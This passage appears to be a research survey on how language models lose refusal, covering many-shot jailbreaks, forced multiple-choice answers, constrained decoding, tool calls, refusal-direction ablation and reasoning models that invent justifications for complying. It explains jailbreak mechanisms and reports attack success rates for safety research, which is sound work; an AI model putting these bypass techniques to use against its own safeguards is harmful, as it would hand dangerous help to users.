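They cite some independent support for the idea that examples in a prompt affect a model much as training on them would. *Learning without training* (2025) rewrites the effect of a prompt as a change to a model's weights, and shows that in a simplified setting this change is exactly one step of gradient descent on a least-squares loss. That makes the idea plausible, but the setting is much simpler than a chat model reading pages of harmful conversation. *COLD-Steer* (2026) estimates how training on a few examples would shift a model's activations, then steers the model with that shift. Its success shows that such shifts can control behaviour, but not that examples in a prompt produce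 them on their own.

The formula also has trouble explaining the drift, because it divides by N and so averages the gradients instead of adding them up. If 16 harmful examples have similar gradients, their average is about the same as the gradient of one, so the predicted shift is no larger. The activations should then not drift further as examples are added unless the step size grows with N, which the derivation does not show.

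A direct test would be to fine-tune the model on the same examples and compare the resulting shift with the drift. Chen and colleagues don't report one. There is some reason to expect a mismatch, since Zhao and colleagues found that fine-tuning models to answer harmful requests hardly changed how harmful those requests appeared at their last token. But they used other models and a different measure, so their finding doesn't rule out a match.

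### What the plot measures

The plot doesn't measure the projection onto the refusal direction, so it can't show whether the drift is a fall in that projection, which would fit the strong account well. The directions that principal component analysis finds need not affect refusal, and Chen and colleagues didn't steer the model along them to check. The harmful prompts used to define the plot were ones a model would normally refuse, so movement away from them could mean that the model no longer represents the prompt as harmful, that its refusal signal is weaker, or both.

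The drift could also reflect the length or format of the prompt, because the prompts that defined the plot stood alone, while the test request followed up to 16 exchanges. Good controls would be a run of harmless examples of the same length and a comparison of successful and failed attempts with the same number of examples. Hu and colleagues found that attention to the harmful request falls as many-example prompts become more effective. This suggests a simpler cause, which is that other text dilutes the request. The same dilution may also affect models that reason at length before they answer.

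### A safety example after the request

Chen and colleagues used their explanation to design a defence. If harmful examples act as harmful training, an example of a refusal should act as a training step in the opposite direction. They add one fixed example, a harmful request paired with a refusal, after the user's request. The table shows attack success rates on HarmBench, judged by Llama Guard 3.

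| Model | No defence | Safety example after the request |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 63.5% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 39.5% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5% | 4.2% |

The undefended rates are uncertain. Chen and colleagues give Qwen's rate with 32 examples as 39.5% in one place, but elsewhere they give 22.0% for 32 examples and 39.5% for 256. The defence works well whichever figure is right. It also does little harm to performance, with Llama's score on school mathematics problems falling only from 78.1% to 77.8%.

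It can't work in the way they propose, however. They write the total shift in the request's activation as the sum of a harmful shift and a safe one:

total shift = shift from the harmful examples + shift from the safety example

But text after the request can't change the request's activations, so the second term is zero. The example can affect only what comes later, such as the assistant-start tokens and the reply.

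The safety example's effect depends heavily on its position. On the same benchmark, the attack success rate on Llama was 58.0% with the example at the start of the prompt, 42.5% with it among the harmful examples and 4.2% with it at the end. So the example helped least in the two positions from which it could change the request's activations. The first-order expansion doesn't predict this either, because a sum of gradients is the same in any order.

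Anil and colleagues had seen something similar in Claude 2.0. Placing twenty refusals before a 205-example attack lowered its success rate only from 61% to 54%, but placing a written warning both before and after the attack lowered the rate to 2%. These results suggest that a reminder works best close to where the reply begins, and that it doesn't need to look like a training example.

The defence might work by getting the model to copy the most recent refusal, but the model doesn't seem to do this indiscriminately. With the safety example, Llama refused 9.2% of harmless requests that sound harmful, up from 9.0% without it. If the model is still this selective after a long run of harmful examples, which Chen and colleagues don't appear to have tested, it must still have some information about the harm that the safety example allows it to use.

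### Examples as evidence about a character

A rival explanation is that the examples serve as evidence about the assistant's character. At the start of a conversation, a chat model assigns a high probability to the assistant being harmless. Each harmful answer in the prompt lowers that probability, and eventually the model continues in the voice of a different sort of character. Moving away from the Assistant Axis could be part of the same change.

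Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, turned this idea into a formula that includes steering as well as examples. In slightly simplified notation:

log-odds of the character = b + a × m + γ × N^p

Here b is the model's starting expectation, m is the amount of steering towards the character and N is the number of examples. The constant a sets how much steering counts, and γ sets how much examples count. The exponent p is below 1, so later examples add less than earlier ones. If, for illustration, b is −6, γ is 1 and p is 0.5, then without steering the log-odds reach zero (even odds) at 36 examples. Steering away from the character enough to subtract 2 from the log-odds raises that number to 64.

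They tested the formula on Llama-3.1 8B with yes-or-no questions about five traits or attitudes, including narcissism and psychopathy, and up to 128 examples. The model did need more examples to adopt a trait when it was steered away from that trait. For steering strengths left out of the fitting, the predicted and actual probabilities had an average correlation of 0.98. The formula also predicted how the effects of examples and steering combine. This is a harder test than fitting one curve, which any flexible S-shaped function might do nearly as well.

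The explanation also fits ordinary safety training. Arora and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Llama-3.1 8B and concluded that chat training made harmful behaviour less likely at the start but no harder to learn from examples. In the formula, that would lower b and leave γ and p unchanged. They caution that their results don't prove that models reason this way, since other formulas fit equally well.

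A little evidence from inside models suggests that they infer from context who is speaking. Anil and colleagues replaced the user and assistant labels in ordinary conversations with unrelated words. Over the first few exchanges, the activations at those words came to line up with the direction that normally separates the two roles.

The character explanation has better evidence than implicit fine-tuning, because Bigelow and colleagues intervened on the model's activations and predicted the result. But agreeing with a narcissistic statement is different from giving instructions for a crime, and they steered with trait vectors, not the refusal direction. The effect of position is also a problem for this explanation. Evidence counts equally wherever it appears in the simple version of the formula, so a refusal should have the same effect at the start as at the end. Instead, one refusal at the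 end outweighs dozens of harmful answers, while the same refusal at the start does almost nothing.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* that in very long prompts, harmless or even meaningless text could weaken refusal as much as harmful examples did. This is a problem for both explanations, because meaningless text provides neither harmful training nor evidence of a harmful character. However, their main experiments also included a hostile instruction, and models mostly resisted when the instruction was safe. Length may therefore have weakened refusal while the instruction pushed models towards answering.

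### Has anyone restored the refusal direction?

No published experiment appears to restore the refusal direction during a many-shot jailbreak. The closest is in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), which studied Falcon-Mamba, a model without attention heads. It used a probe to detect harmful prompts and amplified the refusal direction throughout the replies to them. Attack success fell from 98.0% to 5.0% for jailbreaks that dictate the opening of the reply, from 81.5% to 30.0% for personas, and from 87.0% to 16.5% for fictional framing. The paper did not test many-shot prompts, and amplifying the direction is a weaker test than restoring only what a jailbreak removed.

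Ackerman and Panickssery tried steering against many-shot prompts, but with vectors for the difference between user and assistant and for a model's recognition of its own text. Each intervention was either too weak to stop the jailbreak or so strong that it also disrupted normal learning from examples. Kwon had a similar problem with prefilling. At the best settings, adding a harm direction throughout the reply restored refusal of 71% to 83% of harmful requests, but the model also refused 40% to 50% of harmless ones.

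To test this properly, a researcher would measure the refusal projection at the assistant-start tokens after different numbers of harmful examples, and after equally long runs of harmless ones. They would then add back only the amount that the harmful examples had removed. If refusal returned on harmful requests but not on harmless ones, many-shot jailbreaks would fit the strong account, regardless of what process lowers the projection.

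The researcher could also add back a fixed amount, such as the amount lost at 16 examples, and keep lengthening the prompt. If the refusal direction acts like the trait vectors that Bigelow and colleagues used, this would shift the curve without flattening it, and the model would start to comply again after enough additional examples.

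## Why does the required form of an answer change whether a model refuses?

A model may refuse an open-ended question but answer it when it has to reply with a single letter. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* looks for the cause inside Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. It uses the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a benchmark of 3,668 four-option questions testing hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. These are ordinary exam questions with one correct answer each, not written as attacks.

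The researchers made an open version of every question by removing the options and rewording the question where necessary. They sampled ten answers to each from Llama and eight from Qwen. Llama refused about 10% of the time and Qwen about 1%. When the models were given the options and told to reply with only a letter, they almost never refused. In this format, they answered the questions they tended to refuse in open form about as accurately as the rest.

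### Reading the next word at every layer

The logit lens applies a model's final conversion into word probabilities to earlier layers, to see which word the model would write if it stopped there. This often gives nonsense, because layers can represent the same information in different ways. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, add a translation step for each layer:

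lens prediction = output conversion(A × h + b)

Here h is the residual stream at that layer. Training adjusts the matrix A and the vector b to match the model's final prediction as closely as possible, while the model stays the same. In one layer of Pythia 410M, the directions that most affected the lens's predictions also tended to most affect the model's (rank correlation 0.89).

The researchers tracked refusal in Llama by measuring the probability of the word "I", which opened 99.5% of its refusals and 1.7% of its other answers. On open questions that Llama usually refuses, this probability rises gradually from about layer 11. On multiple-choice questions, it stays near zero, while the probability of the correct letter rises sharply between layers 15 and 18. In Qwen, which has 36 layers, the probability of the correct letter rises sharply between layers 22 and 25.

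This suggests that refusal never starts to form in the multiple-choice format, but the lens can't establish that. The researchers trained separate lenses on open and multiple-choice questions. Since the models almost never refuse in the multiple-choice format, the multiple-choice lens had almost no refusals to learn from. It could show a near-zero probability of refusal even if the middle layers held a refusal signal that later layers overrode. Applying the open-question lens to multiple-choice prompts would be a better test.

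### The refusal direction in both formats

The study also compared activations with its refusal direction. The table shows the cosine similarities in Llama at layer 11, five tokens from the end of the prompt.

| Prompt | Cosine similarity with the refusal direction |
|---|---|
| Harmless reference | 0.03 |
| Usually refused questions, asked as multiple choice | 0.035–0.038 |
| The same questions, asked openly | 0.11–0.12 |
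| Harmful reference | 0.34 |

This fits the strong account, since the format that removes refusal also lowers the refusal signal. But the signal was already modest for the open questions that Llama usually refused, which were only about a quarter of the way from the harmless reference to the harmful one. The extra text in the multiple-choice prompts may also have lowered the cosine similarity without changing the projection. Testing harmless questions in both formats would show how much of the drop comes from the format alone. In Qwen, the similarities were close to zero in both formats, and the refused group had only 67 questions.

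At best, the refusal direction reflects the change in whether a model refuses without explaining it. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* proposes that the attention heads that select the answer letter also suppress refusal.

### Do answer-selection heads suppress refusal?

To find these heads, the researchers ranked every attention head in Llama by how much it directly raised the scores of the four letters. They then ablated the top ten on questions that Llama usually refused when asked openly. The probability of the correct letter fell from 0.77 to about 0.65, and the probability of the refusal word rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Ablating random heads in the same layers changed little. In Qwen, the probability of the correct letter was much harder to lower, and refusal did not return.

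Ablating the heads clearly affects the outcome in Llama but recovers little of the lost refusal, and the model would still usually answer with a letter. Leaving out the letter-only instruction has a far larger effect, because that instruction accounts for most of the loss. With the question and options alone, the refusal word had a probability of about 0.5. Adding the instruction cut this to about 0.05, wherever in the prompt it appeared, while telling the model only that it was answering a multiple-choice question left it between 0.34 and 0.52.

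A bigger problem is that the ablated heads come too late. They are in layers 24 to 31, but the refusal signal is already low at layer 11 and the letter is already settled by layer 18, so the heads can't have caused the difference at layer 11.

They may compete with refusal at the output, as the continuation heads in Llama-2 might. If the four letters start with a combined probability of 0.98, and ablation weakens them all equally until the correct one falls from 0.77 to 0.65, the refusal word would rise from 0.0075 to about 0.065 with no change in its own score. The observed rise is no larger than that, so it needn't mean that refusal has begun to form again.

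Earlier work on harmless questions suggests looking at the middle layers instead. In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) studied several models, including Llama-3.1 8B. They found that attention in a few middle layers determines which letter a model will choose, and that a small set of later heads then makes that letter more probable. Ranking heads by their direct effect on the letters is likely to find these later heads rather than the attention that determines the choice.

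The choice may begin even sooner. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B that could identify the winning option as soon as the model had read the last option. When they reassigned the letters without moving the options, the probes still identified the winning option but not its new letter, which they could detect only near the point of answering. Comparing options could therefore interfere with refusal before any letter appears. To test this, researchers would have to intervene on the earlier choice and then measure the refusal direction.

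### The options or the instruction?

Behavioural work had already shown that the effect is widespread. *When Choices Become Risks* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026, a different team from the many-shot study) tested 14 models on 300 harmful questions in Chinese and English. Every option was harmful, unlike in WMDP. As the wording made the choice more explicit, the average share of answers with concrete harmful detail rose from about 5% to just over 50% in both languages.

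A multiple-choice format doesn't completely prevent refusal, and its effect varies greatly between models. On the Chinese questions, attack success rose from 0% to 72.3% in DeepSeek V3.2 and from 1.0% to 31.0% in GPT-4o, but reached only 1.7% in GPT-5. Many models also began refusing again when the question demanded more detail. In Llama-3.1 8B, success fell from 78.0% to 6.0%.

Removing the options cut GPT-4o's rate from 31.0% to 8.7%, which seems to conflict with the finding that the letter-only instruction matters most. But the WMDP study measured whether Llama began to refuse, while Chen and colleagues measured whether models endorsed or explained something harmful, which is easier when the options supply the harmful content. When Chen and colleagues replaced the options with harmless ones, severely harmful answers nearly vanished, yet the models still usually picked an option. So the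 format may have weakened refusal even with harmless options, without producing harm.

Adding an option to refuse is a useful test because it lets the model refuse without breaking the format. The table shows attack success on the English questions.

| Model | Harmful options only | With an option to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 34.3% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3-Max | 66.0% | 1.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96.7% | 6.7% |
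| Llama-3.1 8B | 70.0% | 64.7% |

The first three models probably still detected the harm, unlike a model that misses it when a request is rewritten as code. A control with harmless questions would test whether these models pick the refusal option whenever it is available. Llama picked that option only 2.0% of the time, so giving a model a way to refuse isn't always enough to make it refuse.

### When the model cannot write a refusal

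An instruction to answer with a letter only discourages refusal, since the model can still write any word. Constrained decoding can make refusal impossible. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains, the software running the model works out which tokens the required format allows at each step. It sets the scores of all other tokens to minus infinity, which gives them a probability of zero:

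new probability = old probability / total probability of the allowed tokens

Suppose a model gives 90% probability to a word that begins a refusal and 4%, 3%, 2% and 1% to the four answer letters. If the software allows only the letters, their probabilities become 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. The model's activations stay the same, including their projection onto the refusal direction. Researchers who measured only the projection and the answer would think the model had overridden its refusal signal, when the software had blocked the refusal.

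The constraint doesn't change the activations that produce the first constrained token, but the model then reads that token, so later activations can change, as they do after a prefilled opening. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code* (2026) points out that safety training usually teaches models to refuse in ordinary prose, which a required grammar can exclude.

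A strict format can also allow refusals. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* describes a system that makes answers follow a developer's template but returns refusals in a separate field. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* let the models choose from their whole vocabulary, so constrained decoding can't explain its results.

### Evidence from tool calls

The closest studies of model internals during structured output concern tool calls, in which a model writes a command for other software to run. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) compared how often eight models refused the same harmful tasks under different conditions. The table gives refusal rates for two of them.

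| Condition | Llama-3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 94.1% | 97.1% |
| Encouraged to use tools, but none available | 96.3% | 99.0% |
| Tools visible, told to answer in prose | 55.1% | 78.7% |
| Told to call a tool | 9.6% | 53.7% |

The models refused less often even when they could see the tools but were told to answer in prose, so the required form of the answer is only part of the cause. The scoring also differed. A judge scored conversations, but when tools were present, responses were searched for particular commands.

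A harm direction derived from conversations still separated harmful from harmless tool prompts fairly well (AUROC 0.76 to 0.91). Models with tools refused less often than models without them at the same reading on a harm direction. Rodríguez and colleagues conclude that tools raise the level of perceived harm at which models refuse. However, they took the reading just before the reply, where their harm and refusal directions nearly coincided, so the reading may partly reflect the refusal signal.

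In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) ran a test close to the fair restoration test described earlier. In four of five models, the projection onto the refusal direction was lower when tools were available. For each prompt with tools, they set the projection at one layer back to its value on a matching prompt without tools, then counted how many unsafe calls stopped. They also ablated the direction on prompts without tools to check whether it controlled refusal at all.

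| Model | Refusal before and after ablation | Unsafe calls stopped by restoration | Replaced by a safe call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 78% → 94% | 24% | 9% |
| Mistral 7B | 49% → 33% | 20% | 6% |
| Command R 7B | 68% → 33% | 34% | 6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 66% → 100% | 90% | 3% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 71% → 59% | 13% | 3% |

Taken at face value, this is evidence against the strong account, because most unsafe calls continued in four models after the signal returned to its earlier level. But ablating the direction increased refusal in Qwen and Gemma, which shouldn't happen with a working refusal direction. All five directions also came from layers more than 80% of the way up the model, where Arditi and colleagues excluded candidates.

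Command R is the most informative case because ablation halved its refusals and its direction was the only one that passed the check for side effects on harmless requests. With the projection restored, the model still made about two-thirds of its unsafe calls. That estimate comes from only about 36 calls, and restoring the projection at a single layer may not have been enough, but the result is some evidence that a weaker refusal signal doesn't fully explain the unsafe calls.

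A model can also refuse a request in writing and still act on it in the same reply. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) found that 33.6% of the tool calls seven models made in response to harmful requests came with a written refusal. Steering along the refusal direction derived from text changed how often four of these models called the tool, sometimes increasing calls and sometimes reducing them. *Mind the GAP* (2026) reports that when GPT-5.2's instructions encouraged tool use, 79.3% of its written refusals came with a forbidden call.

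### What multiple-choice safety scores measure

A WMDP score shows whether a model can pick out hazardous facts, which is useful evidence of what it knows but almost no evidence of whether it would refuse to explain those facts to a user. Many evaluations can't detect refusal at all because they compare only the probabilities of the four answer letters, as Wiegreffe and colleagues did when measuring accuracy. A model that was about to refuse would still be scored on its most probable letter.

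*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* recommends reporting open-ended results alongside multiple-choice ones. Safety training could also make the two differ. Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1 8B on 210 refusals of harmful multiple-choice questions and 210 ordinary answers to harmless ones. Attack success on 60 new harmful questions fell from 65.0% to zero, and the model refused no harmless questions. An earlier version trained only on refusals began refusing harmless multiple-choice questions too. A model whose WMDP score fell after training like this might still have the hazardous knowledge and have only learned to refuse multiple-choice questions about it.

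## How is refusal lost in models that reason before they answer?

An ordinary chat model has to start refusing or answering with the first word of its reply. A reasoning model first writes a chain of thought, which can run to thousands of tokens, and any of them can affect whether it refuses. The refusal signal at the end of the prompt is therefore a weaker predictor of whether the model refuses than it is in a chat model, because the signal could still weaken or strengthen before the answer begins. Most research on this uses plain harmful requests without a jailbreak, so it is better evidence of how reasoning models come to comply than of what a jailbreak changes.

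### When the outcome becomes fixed

*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) tested four open models. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen3-8B learned to reason by distillation, in which a smaller model is trained on text that a larger one wrote. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to teach GPT-OSS-20B to reason, and also trained it to recall and apply a safety policy in its chain of thought.

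The researchers gathered 1,946 harmful and borderline requests from five benchmarks. For each request they sampled five chains of thought, then five answers following each one, for up to 25 answers in all. They scored the answers with StrongREJECT, a judge that combines three ratings:

score = (1 − refusal) × (specificity + convincingness) / 2

The refusal rating is 1 if the model declines and 0 if it doesn't, and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. The overall score is 0 for a flat refusal and close to 1 for a detailed, persuasive harmful answer.

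If the reasoning had no effect, answers that follow the same chain of thought would vary as much as answers that follow different chains of thought. The table gives the standard deviation of the scores, averaged over requests. For this test, the researchers added 500 borderline requests because GPT-OSS-20B refused so many of the others.

| Model | Average score | Standard deviation, all answers | Standard deviation, same chain of thought |
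|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.621 | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.645 | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.484 | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.228 | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Part of this drop comes from the method. A rare outcome that would appear among 25 answers is often absent from five, so small groups look more uniform. If a model complied with a request 5% of the time regardless of its reasoning, the expected standard deviation would still fall from about 0.18 across 25 answers to about 0.09 across five. That could explain much of the drop in the three distilled models, but not the near-total drop in GPT-OSS-20B.

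The results for individual requests are more convincing. For some requests, every answer after one chain of thought scored 0 and every answer after another scored about 1. The model samples its chains of thought at random, so this works like a randomised experiment and shows that the reasoning text affects the outcome.

But the text might have this effect only because it ends by stating what the answer will be. To see when the outcome becomes fixed, Yamaguchi and colleagues cut chains of thought after each sentence and had the model complete each shortened chain ten times. They used 32 requests per model, chosen because different chains of thought had led to different outcomes.

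In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the opening sentence often determined whether the model refused. For one request, two openings with nearly the same meaning led to average scores of 0.98 and 0.00 over 15 continuations. The same openings had broadly similar effects in the Qwen model distilled from the same teacher, although one opening averaged 0.18 in the Llama model and 0.58 in the Qwen model. This looks more like the effect of a prefilled opening than like weighing up a request.

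The outcome developed more gradually in GPT-OSS-20B. Its safety training may be the reason, but the model is also larger and has a different design, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the training.

### How much is settled before the reasoning starts

Those 32 requests show where the outcome becomes fixed when reasoning matters, but they don't show how often it matters. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) used a broader sample of 2,500 harmful requests and several thousand harmless ones. They trained probes on the activation at the first token of the reasoning in Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B to predict whether the final answer would be a refusal. The probes reached an AUROC between 0.84 and 0.95. The first word alone predicted almost nothing, so the activation must have carried information that the word did not.

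Ri and colleagues also cut the reasoning short at 20% of its length and sampled eight answers from that point. The answers nearly always agreed, which they take as evidence that later reasoning rarely changes the outcome. This agreement doesn't quite show that, because all eight answers could differ from the one the model would have given after reasoning in full.

Their more direct test compared each model with its reasoning switched on and off. Between 70% and 97% of requests kept the same majority outcome. With reasoning on, the rest shifted mostly towards refusal in GPT-OSS-20B and mostly towards compliance in the other three models, on both harmful and harmless requests. No model improved at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

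So an early signal predicts most outcomes, and reasoning changes a minority of them, though that minority may be larger in models without safety training for their reasoning. Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, studied models such as s1.1-7B, a version of Qwen2.5 7B fine-tuned on about 1,000 worked problems in science and mathematics. They trained a probe to predict from a model's activations whether its final answer would be safe. The probe's F1 score, which is high only if it finds most of the safe answers and labels few unsafe ones as safe, rose from about 50 out of 100 before any reasoning to between 75 and 80 after all of it, so the activations became more informative as the model reasoned.

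The probe also beat people and language models that read the reasoning as text. On one benchmark it scored 69, compared with 52 for GPT-4.1-nano. A chain of thought might contain a statement that a request is illegal and still lead to harmful instructions, so the text doesn't reliably show whether a refusal signal is present.

### Ablating the refusal direction

Yamaguchi and colleagues tested whether ablating a refusal direction still removes refusal when a model reasons before answering. They built refusal directions by comparing requests the model consistently refused with requests it consistently answered. All the requests were harmful or borderline, so these directions are less likely to mix refusal with harmfulness than directions that use everyday instructions for contrast. They took one direction from the template tokens at the end of the prompt and another from the average over the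 whole chain of thought.

The table shows how many of 487 held-out requests each model refused.

| Model | No ablation | End-of-prompt direction ablated | Reasoning direction ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 38.7% | 10.1% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 29.8% | 4.1% | 3.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.0% | 8.5% | 7.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 93.4% | 7.0% | 3.5% |

These figures make ablation look more reliable than it was. A request counted as refused only if its answers averaged below 0.4, so up to 60% of the answers to a request not counted as refused could still be outright refusals. On 24 requests that all four models had always refused, the average score after ablation ranged from 0.29 to 0.89, and was between 0.50 and 0.60 for both directions in Qwen3-8B. The standard deviations for Qwen3-8B were close to the largest possible, which suggests that ablation removed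 about half of the refusals completely and left the rest unchanged. The researchers also used some of the held-out requests to choose the layers, which would make the results look slightly better.

Ablation also lowered the models' scores on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and a set of hard reasoning puzzles. The models typically lost between 5% and 30% of their original score, so a model that had scored 50% would score between 35% and 47.5%. Only two of the 12 comparisons showed no loss. Arditi and colleagues had found only slight losses in ordinary chat models.

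Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that a single direction separates refusal from general ability less cleanly in reasoning models. That may be right, but these benchmark tests ablated a direction averaged over the chain of thought, and that direction could contain features of reasoning itself. Small errors are also more likely to spoil a long solution. Ablating a random direction would help separate these explanations, but the study reports no such test.

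The evidence for a single direction is weakest in GPT-OSS-20B. When its end-of-prompt direction was ablated, 40% of its chains of thought never finished, and some looped or turned into gibberish. Refusal in this model might depend on several directions, as it seems to in some newer chat models, or this estimate of the direction might be poor.

### Steering with the reasoning held fixed

If some of the refusal is in the reasoning text, changing the activations may not be enough to remove it. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond a Single Direction*, using DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and 100 harmful JailbreakBench requests that the model normally refused. They built one refusal direction from the end of the prompt and another from the marker that closes the reasoning. They then steered against refusal at one layer while varying how they handled the chain of thought.

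| Steering | Chain of thought | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| None | Original | 0% |
| End-of-prompt direction | Original, held fixed | 39% |
| End-of-reasoning direction | Original, held fixed | 43% |
| End-of-prompt direction | None | 70% |
| End-of-prompt direction | Written under steering | 94% |
| None | Written earlier under steering, then reused | 48% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that the chain of thought works against the steering. But the fixed reasoning came from runs in which the model had refused, so much of it presumably argued for refusal or announced one. The gap between 39% and 70% therefore shows only that reasoning which led to one refusal supports another, not that reasoning supports refusal in general. A useful control would be to fix the chain of thought to the model's reasoning about an unrelated harmless question.

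There is also no result for the model with neither reasoning nor steering, so we can't tell how much of the 70% is due to steering and how much the model would have answered anyway.

In the test in the last row of the table, steering was off and only the text the model had written under it remained, yet the model complied with 48 requests that it normally refused. So a change in activations can produce text that later has much of the same effect without further intervention. This also explains why 94% is so much higher than 39%. When the model writes its reasoning under steering, both the text and the activations push it toward complying.

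These results come from one model, and compliance varied with the layer. The scoring is also rough, since the automated judge agreed with human labels on 86% of a sample of 50 responses. A search for stock refusal phrases did worse, finding only 36% of the refusals.

### The refusal cliff

The best-known account of how reasoning models lose refusal is that they keep it until the very end. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, trained a probe to predict refusal from the last layer's activations:

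refusal score = σ(w · h + b)

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. They applied the probe at every token, from the start of the prompt to the end of the reasoning. In models with poor safety, including both distilled DeepSeek models, the score on harmful requests rose, stayed level through most of the reasoning, and then dropped sharply over the last few tokens. This drop, which they call the refusal cliff, occurs at the fixed template tokens that close the chain of thought, just before the answer.

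On the plateau, the scores were about as high as those of related models with good safety. Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking had little or no cliff, and in models like these the score could even rise at the end. We earlier called this a lost signal.

However, the probe may not have measured the same thing throughout. Yin and colleagues trained it only at the final token, on harmful requests that the model refused and harmless ones that it answered, so it could have learned to detect harm, refusal or both. A high score during the reasoning might mean only that the model was writing about something harmful. If so, the plateau would show recognition of harm, and there may have been no refusal signal during the reasoning to lose.

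Results from Ri and colleagues fit this reading. At each point in the reasoning, they measured how far apart refused and answered cases were, relative to the variation within each group. The separation was high at the first token, low through the middle and high again at the end. If the plateau tracked a coming refusal, the separation should have been higher in the middle. But Ri and colleagues studied mostly different models, and the text in the middle of a chain of thought varies a lot between cases, which alone would lower the measured separation.

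It would help to train a separate probe at each position, using only harmful requests, some that the model refused and some that it answered. If the cliff still appeared, that would be much better evidence that a refusal signal had been present and then vanished.

### The heads behind the cliff

The closing template tokens are the same in every conversation, so anything specific to the request has to reach them through attention. Yin and colleagues therefore took the output of each attention head at the cliff and ran it through the probe alone:

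head's score = w · (output of that head) + b

A few heads, mostly in the deeper layers, strongly lowered the refusal score and were named refusal suppression heads. Ablating only 3% of all heads, by setting the outputs of these suppression heads to zero, brought attack success below 10%. Before ablation, attack success on JailbreakBench was about 32% for the 8B DeepSeek model and 31% for the 7B one. On a set of adversarial prompts, it was 19% and 38%, respectively. Ablating 10% of the heads more than doubled the refusal score.

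This is stronger evidence than the probe readings because it shows that the heads affect behaviour, but it doesn't show how. Like the continuation heads in Llama-2, they may weaken refusal or push towards answering, and the probe's score would fall in either case.

Attack success is also a problematic measure because it falls whenever a model stops producing harmful text, even if the model produces nonsense instead. Yin and colleagues say they ablated no more than 3% of heads in these tests because removing many can make generation collapse. They do not report a comparison with random heads or how often the ablated models refused harmless requests.

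They also used the cliff to choose training data. Fine-tuning on the 700 examples with the largest drops cut attack success on JailbreakBench to 5% in the 8B model and 3% in the 7B model, nearly as low as training on all 40,000 or so. This doesn't confirm that the cliff is the cause, because a small number of examples may be enough however they are selected. Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, got refusal rates above 95% in a model derived from s1.1-7B by adding only 50 randomly chosen safety examples to its training data.

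### Losing refusal earlier in the reasoning

Refusal can also weaken well before the last tokens. In *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025) found that long harmless reasoning lowers a harmful request's projection onto the refusal direction. They call this refusal dilution. It fits the strong account well and resembles the fall in attention to the request that Hu and colleagues found with many-example prompts.

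Reasoning models sometimes generate their own justifications for complying. Yong and Bach studied s1.1-7B and similar models, in which training on mathematics or code had raised attack success from under 5% to between 60% and 95%. Given a plainly harmful request, these models would assume that the user had an unstated legitimate purpose. Between 20% and 60% of the successful attacks included at least one sentence assuming such a purpose. When asked directly, the models still recognised 95–99% of the same requests as unsafe.

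To test the effect of such a sentence, the researchers paused s1.1-7B after it had written one and had the model rewrite it until the justification was gone, leaving everything before it unchanged. In 102 cases that they had checked by hand, they compared projections onto a compliance direction and a perceived-harm direction before and after each version of the sentence. With the original, the compliance projection rose by 3.1 and the perceived-harm projection fell by 2.9. With the rewritten version, neither changed by more than 0.2.

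The sentence clearly caused the shift in projections. It is harder to say whether it changed the model's assessment of the request, because a sentence about a legitimate purpose is itself less harmful text, and the researchers measured the projection at that sentence's last token. They also didn't report whether the final answers changed in the rewriting experiment, only the projections.

Their steering results help with this. Adding the perceived-harm direction just after the justification restored refusals, and higher strengths restored more. In one version, they set the strength at each layer based on how far the projection had fallen there, scaled down to keep the text fluent. This is close to the fair restoration test described earlier, but they give only one example of it. A test on harmless requests would also have been useful, since harmfulness directions can make chat models refuse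 those too.

Once a model's reasoning has moved towards compliance, it seldom returns to refusal. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) measured this with 1,000 harmful prompts and found that answers were less safe the more harmful the reasoning became.

### Why reasoning seems to work in both directions

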